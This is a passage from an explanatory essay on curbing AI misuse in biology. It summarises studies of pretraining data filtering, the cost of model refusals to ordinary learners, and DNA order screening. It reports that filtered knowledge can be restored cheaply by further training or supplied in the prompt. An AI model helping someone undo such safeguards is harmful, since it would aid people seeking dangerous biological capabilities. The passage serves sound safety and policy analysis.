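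O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch to test this. Their strictest filter removed every document containing two or more terms from a list linked to biological threats, about 8% of the main training data. Models trained on the filtered data did much worse on questions about dual-use biology, but the researchers detected no loss in unrelated subjects. The models still did much worse on those questions after 10,000 steps of further training on the removed subjects, while earlier methods usually failed within a few hundred steps.

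Filtering training data doesn't make a model refuse, so users see fewer refusals. But when the filter removes a harmless document by mistake, nobody can see the error. A biology student might get a confident wrong answer because the model was never trained on the relevant textbook chapter.

More precise filtering reduces this problem. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and word fragments from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge and tried to remove it while keeping biology. For the same loss of medical ability, their method damaged biology less than removing documents. Their largest model learned medicine so inefficiently that an unfiltered model could have matched it with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. When whole documents were removed,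 the fraction was about 1/30.

The main weakness of filtering training data is that users can supply the missing information later. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could use dangerous information given in the prompt. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that undoing the *Deep Ignorance* filter by further training would cost less than $100, if the attacker has suitable data and knows how to train a model.

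Maiwald and colleagues tested models trained on protein sequences. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at predicting how mutations affect viruses but barely changed their performance on other proteins. Further training on the missing data restored the ability for about $80 or less, even in the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so undoing this kind of filtering in a leading open-weight chatbot might cost far more, but nobody appears to have tested that.

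In the largest model, the losses also fell mainly on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. The correlation between predicted and measured effects fell by 0.34 for retroviruses but by only 0.02 for the influenza family. These averages are rough because they come from only six and nine sets of measurements, respectively. If they hold up, the losses are poorly targeted, because an HIV researcher would lose a useful tool while somebody interested in pandemic flu would lose almost nothing.

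Filtering is therefore most useful against novices, who may lack the data or skill to undo it. It might also give learners who leave because of refusals a safer model to use, provided that model still knows ordinary biology. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the provider of a closed model could also filter out dual-use knowledge, keep it in a separate database, and connect that database only for trusted users.

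### Screening DNA orders

Society can also move some of the burden of preventing misuse away from AI models. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk* argues for guarding the physical steps that a biological attack needs, such as buying synthetic DNA and specialised equipment. These safeguards work whether the attacker used an open-weight model, a closed one or none.

In the break-even rule, better screening lowers H, because a dangerous answer does less harm when the attacker can't get the materials. If screening halved H, the threshold for blocking would rise from one malicious request in 200,000 to one in 100,000, and providers could justify refusing less. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the effect of screening only in combination with safeguards on AI models, so the effect of screening alone is unclear. DNA suppliers and the laboratories that buy from them would bear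 the cost of the extra checks, rather than pupils who want to know how a virus enters a cell.
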